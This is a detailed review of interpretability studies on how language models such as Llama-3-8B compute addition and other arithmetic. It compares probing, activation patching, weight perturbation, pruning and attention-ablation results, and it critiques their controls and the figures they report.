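In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a commercial model from Anthropic using the method of *Circuit Tracing* (2025). This method builds a replacement model by swapping the MLP layers for a more interpretable component trained to imitate them. Researchers then trace how the component's features contribute to one another and to the answer.

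For addition, they found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, and the other determines its last digit. For 36 + 59, the second path includes a feature that is active when one operand ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promotes answers ending in 5. Combining an estimate in the nineties with a last digit of 5 gives 95.

Because the tracing takes place in a replacement model, a path could reflect how the replacement imitates the MLP layers rather than how the original model computes. *Circuit Tracing* therefore includes tools for validating the paths. Further support comes from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which searched the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the same types of feature, using all 10,000 additions of numbers from 0 to 99. It found ordinary neurons of these types, including one in layer 21 that tracks the last digit of the sum and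 one in layer 28 that tracks the tens digit.

### Four stages without interventions

In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) studied when different kinds of information become readable in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by training linear classifiers, or probes, on the residual stream at the last token after each layer. The probes distinguished a + b from b + a and a + a almost perfectly by about layer 14. They detected carries and identified the sum by layer 19, but read each digit of the sum reliably only after about layer 28. With the logit lens, the correct answer first became the top-ranked prediction between layers 23 and 31.

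Yan interprets this as the model recognising the problem, computing the result, forming an abstract representation of it and then writing it out. The order of the middle two stages is doubtful. The probes for the sum only had to distinguish values within narrow ranges such as 500 to 509, where only the last digit varies, so they may have detected only that digit.

The interventions also suggest that digits matter earlier. Baeumel and colleagues changed single digits of the answer by replacing activations in layers 15 to 24, and extending the replacement to layer 28 made no significant difference. Yan's study has no interventions, so it shows when information becomes easy to read but not when the model uses it.

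### The same neurons at different grain

The voting example already contains most of these descriptions. Its rules for evenness and for the remainder after division by 5 together fix the units digit, since an even number that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 always ends in 4. These two rules correspond to waves with periods of 2 and 5, and they do the same job as the last-digit path in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The range rule corresponds to a long wave, to the hundreds digit or to the path for approximate size.

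*Arithmetic in the Wild* gives direct evidence that the rules and waves overlap. It identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, which can be grouped by period. Neurons whose activity repeats every T numbers also write to Fourier features with period T. Setting these 28 neurons to zero lowered addition accuracy from 95 to 24 percent, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero lowered it only to 86 percent.

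Baeumel and colleagues found similar agreement between rules and digits. Among the highest-scoring neurons, one active for even results belongs to the units group, and one active for results from 900 to 999 belongs to the hundreds group. They examined only 20 neurons per group and layer and judged the patterns by eye.

Other differences are harder to reconcile. Zhou and colleagues assign much of the exact calculation to attention, whereas most other accounts assign it to MLP layers. One possible reason is that they removed the waves from a GPT-2 XL fine-tuned on addition, while most of the other accounts come from larger models without that fine-tuning. Another is that attention outputs with short waves contain results that earlier MLP layers computed. In GPT-J, the five heads that output the sum attend to the last token and use what earlier MLP layers added there.

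The way researchers select neurons affects both the size of the sets and the apparent overlap between operations. Nikankin and colleagues rank neurons by their effect on the answer, and find that two operations share about 70 percent of their top neurons. The Fisher score instead ranks neurons by how strongly they respond to a digit. With this ranking, addition and subtraction in Llama-3-8B share only 9 to 20 percent of their top 100 neurons. Baeumel and colleagues describe these sets as largely distinct, although the overlap expected by chance is less than 1 percent.

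It is not yet known whether the model uses an algorithm or a collection of rules. A neuron that is active whenever the sum leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 fits both the rotation account and the voting account. The accounts differ on how the model computes the neuron's input, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate that step.

Carries are a problem mainly for the digit-by-digit account. When Baeumel and colleagues ran 347 + 231 with units activations from 347 + 415, the model tended towards 572, with the new units digit but no carry into the tens. They infer that a separate mechanism handles carries. A model with a path for approximate size might not need an explicit carry. For 347 + 415, an estimate close to 760 and a final digit of 2 give 762, provided the estimate is accurate to within about 5. Yan could decode carries from the residual stream by layer 19 using probes, but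 probing can't establish whether the model uses them.

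## Perturbing the weights instead of the activations, 2024 to 2026

Unlike activation patching, weight perturbation affects every prompt and every token, including the tokens of a solution that the model writes out. It does not need a matching second prompt, so it is practical for long word problems, where good prompt pairs are hard to construct.

However, perturbing weights is less informative than patching activations. Patching can show which operand a component carries. If zeroing some weights changes the answer to 25+7 from 32 to 90, or to something that isn't a number, the model needed those weights, but the experiment doesn't show what they contributed. Most of the studies below also measure accuracy on word problems instead of bare sums, so a lower score can mean that the model has become worse at adding, at reading the question or at writing coherent text.

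### Zeroing weights and zeroing activations

For an attention head, the two kinds of intervention can coincide exactly. The output of an attention layer at position t is

a(t) = Σ O_h z_h(t), summed over heads h

where z_h(t) is the weighted sum of value vectors that head h computes at position t, and O_h is that head's block of the output matrix. Setting O_h to zero removes the head's term at every position of every prompt and leaves the layer's other terms as they were. Zero-ablating the head's output at every position does the same thing, so the two experiments must give identical results. The same holds for an MLP neuron and the fixed vector that it adds to the stream.

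In a model without bias terms, zeroing a head's query matrix makes all the head's attention scores equal, so the head still contributes, but it averages over every position it can attend to. In Llama-3-8B, four heads share each value matrix, so zeroing one matrix disables all four. Activation ablation is more flexible than zeroing weights, because the experimenter can restrict it to the last token or replace activations with their average instead of zero.

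### What random noise measures

Multiplicative noise changes each selected weight w to w(1 + ε), and the experimenter can make the noise as weak as they like. When it is weak, a simple formula gives the average damage.

Let L be the loss, a measure of error such as the negative log probability of the right answer, averaged over a set of prompts. Let g_i be the slope of L with respect to weight w_i, and let H_ij be the curvature, which describes how that slope changes as w_j changes. Noise changes w_i by w_i ε_i, so to second order

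L(noisy) − L(intact) ≈ Σ g_i w_i ε_i + ½ Σ Σ H_ij w_i w_j ε_i ε_j

Each ε_i has mean zero, so the first sum averages out. If the draws are independent and have variance s², the average of ε_i ε_j is s² when i and j are the same weight and zero otherwise. That leaves

average change in L ≈ (s²/2) Σ w_i² H_ii

Zeroing sets every ε_i to −1, which gives

change in L ≈ −Σ g_i w_i + ½ Σ Σ H_ij w_i w_j

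This expression includes two things that the average over noise leaves out, the slopes and the interactions between different weights.

Suppose two weights both equal 1, and the loss is half the squared error. In network A, the output is w₁ + w₂ and should be 2. In network B, the output is w₁ − w₂ and should be 0. Adding independent, zero-mean noise with variance s² to each weight raises the average loss by s² in both networks. Zeroing both weights raises the loss by 2 in network A but leaves it at 0 in network B, where the weights cancel each other. An experimenter who used only zeroing would conclude that the weights in B do not matter, although B's output is as sensitive to weight noise as A's.

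Training brings the average slope over the training text close to zero, but the slope for addition problems alone may be far from zero. If Σ g_i w_i is large and positive for addition problems, zeroing these weights can make the model better at addition. The second-order expression is only a rough approximation, because zeroing a weight is a large change.

The curvature also depends on the prompts. When the sum in the noise formula is calculated on additions, it measures how sensitive addition is to changes in a set of weights. Weights that are specific to arithmetic should have a large sum on additions and a small one on ordinary text.

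### Graded noise in picture naming

The most systematic noise experiments come from research on aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles*, damaged one layer at a time in LLaVA-Vicuna 13B, a model that takes images as well as text. They tested 4,840 combinations of layer, share of hidden units affected and spread of the noise. Each damaged model named 175 drawings. They then trained a separate network to infer the damage from a model's responses.

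The network could recover the share of units and the spread of the noise, but it could identify the layer only approximately. The recovered settings still reproduced the original behaviour in 81.4 percent of cases when the researchers applied them to a fresh copy of the model. The intensity of the damage was therefore easier to infer from behaviour than its location.

Location still mattered in the other picture-naming study, where Yang and colleagues compared the pictures that the damaged model failed to name with those that aphasia patients failed to name. The match was closest for damage at layer 22 of 40. They repeated every setting with 50 random seeds, a useful precaution because a single draw of noise may happen to hit important weights.

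The noise in both studies was too strong for the formula above to apply, because it typically changed a weight by at least about the weight's own size. Neither study tested arithmetic. A comparable arithmetic experiment would raise the noise step by step in each layer and compare accuracy on bare sums with accuracy on prompts that contain the same numbers but require no calculation.

### Noise on neurons for "plus" and "therefore"

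Rai and Yao (2024), in *An Investigation of Neuron Activation as a Unified Lens to Explain Chain-of-Thought*, added noise to selected weights in Llama2-7B and measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps. They looked for MLP neurons whose output vectors decode as words related to reasoning, and used GPT-4 to judge the candidates. Their counts add up to 112 neurons, about 0.03 percent of the model's MLP neurons. Of these, 65 promote connectives such as "therefore" and "then", and only 27 promote words or symbols for one of the four arithmetic operations.

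Adding Gaussian noise to the output vectors of these 112 neurons cut accuracy from 16.83 to 4.54 percent. Adding noise to 112 random neurons cut it to 11.37 percent. Rai and Yao conclude that the selected neurons are necessary for reasoning. But the noise in random neurons also eliminated a third of the model's correct answers, so much of the damage was not specific to the selected neurons.

The random neurons also received a weaker intervention. A neuron's activation multiplies any noise in its output vector before the noise reaches the residual stream. On Rai and Yao's standard prompt, the average activation was 2.51 for the selected neurons and 1.15 for random ones. Noise from a selected neuron therefore disturbed the stream about twice as much as the same noise from a random one, which could explain part of the difference in accuracy.

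In Llama3-8B, a small amount of noise in 10 to 20 random neurons lowered accuracy from 45.23 percent to less than 2 percent. When noise in random neurons does that much damage, comparing them with selected neurons can't show anything. Rai and Yao suspect that the noise pushed the model's activations outside their normal range.

### Subtracting the weights that other tasks need

A weight can be important for mathematics because it is important for everything. *Math Neurosurgery* addresses this with a method called MathNeuro, which scores weights on two tasks and discards those that rank highly on both. The score of weight W_ij, which connects input feature j to output i of a matrix, is

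S_ij = Σ |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖, summed over samples

where ‖X_j‖ is the square root of the feature's summed squares over all tokens in a sample. The program takes the top K percent of weights in each layer for each task. It keeps those that are in the set for mathematics but not in the set for the other task.

This score is related to the noise formula because, for a single sample, S_ij squared equals w² H_ii if the loss is half the squared change in the matrix's own output. The score therefore measures how much a weight contributes to the output of its own matrix, and that contribution may not affect the answer.

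The subtraction also works in an unexpected way. Suppose three weights of size 5, 3 and 1 read the same input feature, which has size 4 on mathematics and 3 on other text. If a weight needs a score of at least 10 to enter the top set on either task, the outcome is as follows.

| Weight | Score on mathematics | Score on other text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 15 | in both sets, discarded |
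| 3 | 12 | 9 | kept as specific to mathematics |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | in neither set |

The ratio of the two scores is the same for all three weights because it depends only on the input feature. The method selects the middle weight because its two scores fall on either side of the threshold. This usefully excludes the largest weights, which every task may need, but it does not show that the selected weight is more specific to mathematics than the other two.

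The experiments used five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The mathematics task was GSM8K, and the comparison task was either RACE, a reading test, or MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The researchers scored the weights on 500 samples per task, set the selected weights to zero, and tested the edited model on 200 GSM8K questions. They repeated this five times and reported results for the best of eight values of K.

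In every model, zeroing the selected weights eliminated nearly all correct answers on GSM8K, but it lowered accuracy on RACE and MMLU about as much as zeroing the same number of random weights. When the weights were selected without the subtraction step, zeroing them destroyed performance on all three tasks. In Llama 3.2 1B, the selected weights made up 1.51 percent of the model with MMLU as the comparison and 1.84 percent with RACE. With 100 or more samples, the weights selected using two separate draws of data were roughly 95 percent the same.

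The random control matches the number of weights but not their size. Every selected weight had a high score on mathematics, while most random weights have much lower scores, so zeroing the random set changes each layer's output less. The control tests also differ from GSM8K in format, because RACE and MMLU are multiple-choice, whereas a GSM8K answer requires several sentences of reasoning. A model that can no longer write a solution will fail GSM8K even if it can still add, and in the example in *Math Neurosurgery*, the damaged model's solution to a GSM8K problem is incoherent. However, performance also collapsed on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, which is some evidence against this explanation.

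The study cites the roughly even spread of the selected weights across layers as evidence that mathematical reasoning is distributed throughout the model. But the method picks the top K percent of weights within each layer, so the starting sets are evenly spread by design, and only the share that survives the subtraction can vary between layers.

The researchers also multiplied the selected weights by 1.1, or by 1.01 in the 8-billion-parameter model. This raised GSM8K accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points (6 to 12 of the 200 questions), a relative gain of 4 to 17 percent. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the relative gain was 5 to 35 percent. They tried several proportions of weights and several scaling factors and kept the best, which probably inflates these gains. Scaling random weights also helped some models.

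### When pruning raises the score

Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, applied MathNeuro to three models in English, German, French and Hindi. They removed strongly quantitative subjects from MMLU before the subtraction. English had the most mathematics-specific weights. The sets for different languages partly overlapped, with the most overlap in the middle layers.

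They also tested much smaller values of K. The table gives accuracy in percent, calculated from the relative changes they report, for Llama 3.2 1B in English, with RACE as the comparison task.

| Top weights considered per layer | GSM8K | RACE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 37.9 |
| 0.01% | 25.5 | 37.7 |
| 0.1% | 6.3 | 37.6 |
| 1% | 1.3 | 37.1 |
| 5% | 2.2 | 30.3 |
| 15% | 1.2 | 32.7 |

With the top 0.1 percent, the model lost four fifths of its correct answers on GSM8K and almost none on RACE. This is better evidence of specificity than the results for larger sets. RACE questions have four options, so guessing gives 25 percent, and the intact model scores only 12.9 points above that. With the top 5 percent, the model lost 7.6 points on RACE, which is a 20 percent relative drop but 59 percent of its advantage over guessing.

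When Shomali and colleagues zeroed random portions of the selected weights, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the share removed, and different portions of the same size gave similar results. No small core within the set therefore accounts for the effect. This fits a skill that depends on many weights, each contributing a little, though general damage could produce the same proportional decline.

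Zeroing about 16,000 weights in Qwen3 4B, chosen from the top 0.001 percent, surprisingly raised its English GSM8K score from 73.5 to 87.7 percent. This was under strict scoring, which accepts an answer only in the expected form, such as "The answer is 5". Under flexible scoring, which looks for any number in the text, the score rose only from 81.5 to 85.3 percent. When the researchers used MMLU as the comparison task, the strict score rose to 80.0 percent while the flexible score fell to 70.7 percent.

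Shomali and colleagues read the outputs and found that the edit had fixed some calculations but had mainly changed the form of the solutions. The model wrote shorter solutions, which were less likely to hit the length limit, and followed the format of the worked examples in the prompt. An even smaller edit, based on the top 0.0001 percent, had the opposite effect, lowering the strict score to 57.5 percent but the flexible score only to 76.5 percent.

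The flexible score is also unreliable. In German, the intact Qwen model scored 68.5 percent on the strict measure but 40.0 percent on the flexible one, so the flexible program must have picked out the wrong number from many answers that were correct and properly stated. On either measure, a GSM8K score may change by several points for reasons unrelated to arithmetic.

The scaling results are more closely connected to calculation. In the cases that Shomali and colleagues examined, scaling up the selected weights mostly corrected arithmetic slips and left the reasoning much as it was. But the effect was small. The largest English gain in Llama 3.2 1B was 9.7 percent in relative terms, or about 3 points, and English scores in the two larger models changed by −1.4 to +2.4 percent.

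### Controls of the same size

Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, were more careful about the size of the intervention. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple parts. Each part takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by a strength called a singular value, and outputs the result along one direction. They deleted the strongest 1 percent of these parts in a block of layers, which means two parts for an attention head with 128 active directions. They chose the layers with a rule based only on the weights, which selected layers 16 to 24 in Llama-3.1-8B.

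For comparison, they deleted random directions that removed the same amount of squared weight. They also tried random perturbations that matched the deletion's effect on the typical size of activations and on the spread of attention scores. In all 20 combinations of four models and five reasoning benchmarks, deleting the strongest directions did more damage than the average of five random controls. The difference remained significant in 18 combinations after correction for multiple tests.

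The table shows how many points Llama-3.1-8B lost after edits to different parts of the model. ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice science questions, and perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

| Weights edited | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key matrices | 25.1 | 18.6 | 0.10 |
| Value and output matrices | 14.7 | 10.4 | 0.08 |
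| All attention matrices | 29.6 | 22.7 | 0.16 |
| MLP matrices | 17.2 | 14.8 | 0.14 |
| Attention and MLP matrices | 32.4 | 26.0 | 0.22 |
| Random control | 2.6 | 1.9 | 0.05 |

Editing the attention and MLP matrices separately lowered GSM8K scores by a combined 46.8 points, but editing both together lowered the score by only 32.4. Some overlap is inevitable because the intact model scored only 57.8 percent and can lose each correct answer only once. The separate losses therefore don't reliably show how much the attention and MLP layers each contribute.

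The controls rule out the size of the edit as the main explanation, but they do not show that the deleted directions serve mathematics. Accuracy fell nearly as much on science questions as on word problems. It also fell from 73.6 to 61.8 percent on a test of coreference, which requires working out what a word such as "she" refers to in a long text. Shihab and colleagues therefore do not describe the effect as specific to reasoning. On 400 examples, the edited heads gave 18 points less of their attention to the relevant tokens, and the model more often attached a value to the wrong person or object. A model with this fault would fail many word problems even if it could still add the numbers it retrieved.

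### Removing a whole layer

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, zeroed every attention and MLP weight in one layer at a time. In the Llama and Qwen models they used, the residual stream then passes through that layer unchanged. (The paper's formula adds a normalisation step, but these models normalise the stream only on the way into attention and the MLP.)

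They tested four versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B: the base model, one trained to follow instructions, one trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, and one trained by reinforcement learning. On GSM8K and MATH500, removing the most important layers lowered accuracy by 60 to 80 percent. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the largest drops were only 10 to 30 percent. The critical layers for mathematics were layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama. These were largely the same in all four versions, so later training apparently did not move their function to other layers.

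Removing layer 1 in Qwen, or either of the first two layers in Llama, left the model unable to write coherent text. Nepal and colleagues connect this to earlier work on "super weights", a very small set of parameters that a model's fluency depends on. A search that measured only mathematics would rank these early layers at the top, even though their role is not specific to mathematics.

Removing a layer may hurt mathematics more than trivia partly because a word problem has more steps, each of which can fail. Suppose removing a layer makes each step of any task 80 percent reliable. Accuracy then falls by 20 percent on a one-step factual question and by 67 percent on a five-step problem, since 0.8⁵ is 0.33. The same damage per step could therefore produce losses within the two ranges that Nepal and colleagues report. But if this were the whole explanation, accuracy on TriviaQA should also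 dip at layers 15, 18 and 23, only less deeply, and Nepal and colleagues found no critical layers for that task.

The sample answers suggest that the arithmetic itself failed. When asked how long it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages per 20 minutes, Qwen without layer 23 correctly set up the division 120/0.4 but gave the result as 2,400 instead of 300. Llama without layer 15 also chose the right operations but calculated 20/8 as 4 instead of 2.5.

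### Plain sums instead of word problems

To test this directly, members of the same group removed single layers and asked the model for one-digit answers to 200 problems such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026, *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*). They compared the model's scores for the digits 0 to 9 as the first token of the answer, so the model did not have to write out any reasoning or follow a format.

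In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing layers near the middle sharply lowered both accuracy and the log probability of the right digit. The same layers were important for GSM8K. Removing layers around those that mattered most for mathematics in Llama and Qwen left the quality of the generated text largely intact, so broken text can't explain the loss in these cases. Many of the errors on word problems probably come from failed calculations. For example, one damaged model correctly worked out that 32 chickens laid 6 eggs each per day, but then gave the total as 364.

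The problems still require more than a single addition. The model has to compute 7 + 5 − 6, for example, in a single pass, and the intact Llama model got only about 60 percent of the problems right. The results may therefore partly reflect how the model handles an intermediate value.

Removing a quarter of the layers lowered average accuracy on these problems to 29 percent across three model families. Further training on answers written by the intact model recovered only part of the loss. Shrestha and colleagues also tested Minitron, a publicly released version of Llama-3.1-8B with half its layers removed. The original model scored 58 percent and the pruned one 13 percent, and arithmetic had not recovered after training on nearly 100 billion tokens. These results show that the removed layers are hard to replace, but they don't show that those layers contained only arithmetic.

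Removing Qwen's layer 23, the critical layer for mathematics, also caused a sharp rise in unbalanced parentheses in the code the model wrote. Summarising news articles was much less sensitive to the removal of single layers. Layer 23 therefore seems to support several tasks that require exact symbols, not only arithmetic.

The results for Llama agree better with the activation studies. Nepal and colleagues also zeroed attention and MLP weights separately in the instruction-tuned model. At layer 15, both contributed to the loss. At layer 18, zeroing the MLP did about as much damage as removing the whole layer, while zeroing attention had little effect. In line with this, Nikankin and colleagues found a layer 15 head that carries the second operand in the closely related Llama-3-8B, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* found addition neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. But the head that carries the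 first operand is in layer 16, which Nepal and colleagues do not single out as critical.

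## Removing attention layer by layer, 2025 to 2026

The operands can reach the last token only through attention, so removing attention one layer at a time should show when they get there. Two studies restricted attention in Llama-3-8B in different ways, and their results agree on where this transfer ends. Removing attention from the first layers of a model also ruins its arithmetic, but probably for a different reason. Layer numbers in this section start from 0 unless stated otherwise, so Llama-3-8B has layers 0 to 31.

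### Replacing early layers with an average

Mamidanna and colleagues wanted to know how little of its network a model needs for mental math. On problems of the form A + B + C, they first looked for early layers of Llama-3-8B in which tokens don't need information about each other's values.

They couldn't simply switch off attention in these layers, because it may also do general work there, such as marking a number as the second operand of a sum. They therefore developed context-aware mean ablation. After the first L layers, it replaces the residual stream at position t with

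x̃(t, L) = E[ m(x′, t, L) ], averaged over prompts x′ with the same token at position t

where m(x′, t, L) is the vector that the model computes at position t after L layers when given prompt x′. The prompts in the average have different operands but the same operators, spaces and equals sign.

For 25+7, the vector at "7" becomes the average over 0+7, 1+7 and so on up to 100+7. It still reflects that a 7 follows a plus sign but contains nothing about the 25. The vector at "25" doesn't change, because no operand comes before it. At "=", the average covers all pairs of operands, so every addition problem gets the same vector.

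If the model had already computed 32 at the "7" and relied on it, the ablation would replace the 32 with a blend of all the sums from 7 to 107, and the model would probably answer wrongly.

The average keeps information about the operator because every prompt in it has the same one, so the last token can still receive the plus sign early. The method is therefore compatible with the circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found, in which a head in layer 2 attends to the operator.

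### Two layers of transfer

Mamidanna and colleagues restricted attention directly in the later layers by setting a token's attention score for every forbidden position to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives those positions zero weight. They always allowed attention to the special token that opens the prompt, because heads often put much of their attention there and blocking it ruined the model's performance.

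They then reduced the model in three steps:

1. They replaced the output of the first layers with averages. Performance stayed high when this covered layers 0 to 14 and collapsed when it also covered layer 15.
2. In the remaining layers, they let every token except the last attend only to itself and the opening token. This did no further damage.
3. They shortened the stretch of layers in which the last token could attend to the others. Two layers, 15 and 16, were enough.

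From layer 17 on, the last token also attends only to itself and the opening token, so it has to finish the calculation with what it has already received. Mamidanna and colleagues call this reduced model the All-for-One subgraph. (They describe it as having 14 averaged layers, but layers 0 to 14 make 15.)

Starting the restricted attention at or before layer 6 lowered performance. The averages preserve what early layers normally add from context, but a token that can attend only to itself has no access to that context.

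In the reduced model, the vector at B never contains information about A, so the model can't compute A + B there and add C later. It first combines information from the three operands at the last token. *Memory or Reasoning?* (2025) reports a similar workflow for expressions that mix operations, but adds that some answers depend on an intermediate result that the model forms at the last token. The two findings are compatible, because the All-for-One subgraph rules out intermediate sums only at earlier positions. The subgraph also shows only what is sufficient, so the full model might still compute A + B at an earlier position without needing that sum.

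### Results by task

Mamidanna and colleagues define faithfulness as the share of problems the full model solves that the reduced model also solves. This measure is stricter than the logit ratio that Nikankin and colleagues used. Mamidanna and colleagues designed the subgraph for A + B + C in Llama-3-8B, then used the same layers for the other tasks and for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | Llama-3-8B, accuracy of full model | Llama-3-8B, faithfulness | Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy of full model | Llama-3.1-8B, faithfulness |
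|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| A + B − C | 0.932 | 0.944 | 0.956 | 0.974 |
| A − B + C | 0.296 | 0.312 | 0.977 | 0.967 |
| A − B − C | 0.748 | 0.995 | 0.956 | 0.983 |
| A + B | 0.962 | 0.854 | 0.953 | 0.771 |
| A − B | 0.899 | 0.987 | 0.518 | 0.889 |
| A × B | 0.937 | 0.710 | 0.737 | 0.503 |
| A ÷ B | 0.966 | 0.887 | 0.814 | 0.779 |

The worst result in Llama-3-8B is for A − B + C, which the full model also usually gets wrong. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that the model has no consistent way of solving these problems. Llama-3.1-8B can solve them, and the same two transfer layers give a faithfulness of 0.967 in that model.

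Surprisingly, faithfulness after the reduction is lower for adding two numbers than for adding three. The prompt format seems to be part of the reason. Changing the prompt from "A+B=" to "The sum of A and B is" raised faithfulness in Llama-3-8B from 0.854 to 1.000. The two-operand expressions are the only prompts that end in "=" instead of a space, but subtraction in this format reached 0.987, so the ending alone doesn't explain the difference.

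Of the two-operand tasks, multiplication loses the most accuracy in both models. Llama-3-8B gets 94 percent of products right, but the reduced model gets 29 percent of those wrong. This may be because multiplication needs operand information in more layers, or needs information to pass between the operands before it reaches the last token. Nikankin and colleagues also needed more heads for multiplication than for the other operations.

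### Blocking one layer in the full model

A reduced model can work even if the full model doesn't depend on the same layers. To test whether it does, Mamidanna and colleagues took the full Llama-3-8B and, one layer at a time, blocked the last token's attention to all earlier tokens except the first. Performance dropped sharply on every task when they blocked layer 15, and on all but two when they blocked layer 16.

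Blocking layer 13 also hurt A − B + C and A − B − C. This was unexpected because the reduced model replaces layer 13 with an average and still has a faithfulness of 0.995 on A − B − C. One possible explanation is that layer 13 helps bring the operators to the last token. Blocking attention removes information about both operators and operands, while the average removes only information about the operands. Mamidanna and colleagues leave the question open.

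### Five heads out of 64

Layers 15 and 16 have 64 heads between them. Mamidanna and colleagues removed these heads from the reduced model one by one, always choosing the head whose removal did the least harm. After 59 removals, five heads remained and accuracy on A + B + C was still 95.5 percent. When they repeated the search in the full model, the same five heads remained and accuracy was 98.8 percent.

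Removing these five heads next, one at a time, eliminated almost all of the reduced model's accuracy. It fell to 93.0 percent without head 31 of layer 15, to 64.5 percent after head 1 of layer 16 was also removed, and to 8.5 percent after head 13 of layer 15 was removed. Removing head 21 of layer 16 last lowered accuracy only from 1.5 to 0.5 percent, because there was almost none left to lose. The search removed the most dispensable heads first, so this small drop doesn't mean the head is unimportant.

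Three of the five heads have clear roles. From the last token, head 21 of layer 16 attends mostly to the first operand, head 13 of layer 15 to the second, and head 3 of layer 15 to the third. Nikankin and colleagues had already found the first two heads for problems with two operands, so the model appears to use the same heads for the first two operands and an additional one for the third.

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found the same two heads in Llama-3.1-8B, head 21 of layer 16 and head 13 of layer 15, without looking at attention to operands. They zeroed random sets of heads, measured GSM8K accuracy each time, and estimated each head's contribution with a regression that assumes only a few heads matter. Zeroing these two heads alone lowered GSM8K accuracy by 35 points.

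The order of the two layers also fits the patching results of Baeumel and colleagues, in which the second operand reaches the last token in layer 15 and the first operand reaches it in layer 16. Four studies with different interventions therefore point to the same two layers, and three of them point to the same two heads. All four used Llama-3-8B or the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, so their agreement is evidence only about these two models.

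### Where the reduced model fails

Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J have less distinct boundaries. Performance declined gradually as Mamidanna and colleagues extended the averaging to more layers, and the last token needed more layers to receive information from the other tokens. They settled on layers 9 to 15 for Pythia and 9 to 16 for GPT-J. The GPT-J range includes layers 9 to 14, where Kantamneni and Tegmark found most of the heads that carry operands.

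| Model | A + B | A − B | A × B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, faithfulness | 0.620 | 0.551 | 0.780 | 0.490 |
| GPT-J, faithfulness | 0.647 | 0.506 | 0.794 | 0.440 |

Multiplication has the highest faithfulness in these models, the reverse of the pattern in Llama. Easy problems may explain this more than the mechanism does. The full Pythia model gets only 13.1 percent of products right. Among all pairs of operands from 0 to 100 with a product below 1,000, about 12 percent include a 0 or a 1. If the prompts sample these pairs evenly, most of the products that Pythia gets right could be trivial.

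The choice of ablation matters even more than the choice of model. Mamidanna and colleagues tried four simpler substitutes for the averages in layers 0 to 14 of Llama-3-8B:

- copying each token's original embedding straight to layer 15
- averaging over prompts made of random tokens
- letting each token attend only to itself and the opening token
- running each token through the layers on its own, preceded only by the opening token

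All four gave a faithfulness of zero. A researcher who had used only one of them would have concluded that the operands must interact before layer 15. The third and fourth also show that the model fails if tokens can't gather any context in the early layers. The averages supply that context in the same form for every problem of a given type.

The reduced model also failed on two kinds of prompt that the full Llama-3-8B answers almost perfectly. The table shows its faithfulness when the same sums and differences are worded differently.

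| Prompt | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| "The sum of A and B is" | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| "What is the sum of A and B?" | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| "If you add A to B, you will get" | 0.995 | 0.905 |
| Word problem about cookies | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Python program that prints the result | 0.001 | 0.020 |

Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that these two kinds of prompt require further components for understanding language or code. The failures may also occur because the reduced model lets operand values travel only once, straight to the last token. In a program such as "a = 25; b = 7; print(a + b)", 25 might need to move first to the "a" inside the parentheses and then to the last token. The averages prevent the first move in the early layers, and the restricted attention prevents it in later ones. Whatever the cause, the two-layer transfer describes how the model handles direct questions and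 may not hold for the word problems in GSM8K.

Mamidanna and colleagues also needed every number to be a single token, so they could not test digit-by-digit models such as Qwen and Gemma.

### Zeroing all late attention

In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yao Yan studied how Llama-3-8B does addition after the operands arrive. The prompts had the form "Calculate: 347+231 = ", with operands up to 999 and three-digit sums. The model answered about 99 percent of them correctly.

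Yan first used activation patching on pairs of problems that the model gets right. At a chosen layer, Yan replaced the residual stream with values from a source problem, either at the last token or at all other positions. A patch succeeded only if the model then gave the source problem's exact sum.

Up to layer 16 (Yan counts layers from 1), patching the last token never succeeded, while patching all the other positions succeeded about 99 percent of the time. From layer 17 on, patching the last token always succeeded and patching the other positions almost never did, so by then everything that determines the answer is at the last token.

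This doesn't show that the model has stopped using attention, so Yan also zeroed the output of every attention layer from a chosen layer to the end. On problems that the intact model answers correctly, zeroing layers 17 to 32 reduced accuracy to about 0, but starting at layer 18 instead left it at 99.9 percent or higher.

The last layer whose attention the model needs is therefore layer 16, counting from 0, as in the All-for-One subgraph. The paper also says that the model stays accurate when the ablation starts at layer 17. This agrees with the reported accuracy only if the sentence counts from 0, since counting from 1 would put the boundary one layer earlier. The appendix numbers the final layer 31, which is its number counting from 0, so the paper seems to mix the two ways of counting.

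Yan's test removes more attention than the All-for-One subgraph, which still lets each token attend to itself and to the opening token. Zeroing a component can make it look necessary when it isn't, because later layers receive unusual inputs, but is much less likely to make a necessary component look unnecessary. Near-perfect accuracy after zeroing 15 attention layers is therefore strong evidence that the MLP layers can finish the calculation without them. Two of the zeroed heads, in layers 26 and 28, have outputs that decode to the answer in Mamidanna and colleagues' analysis.

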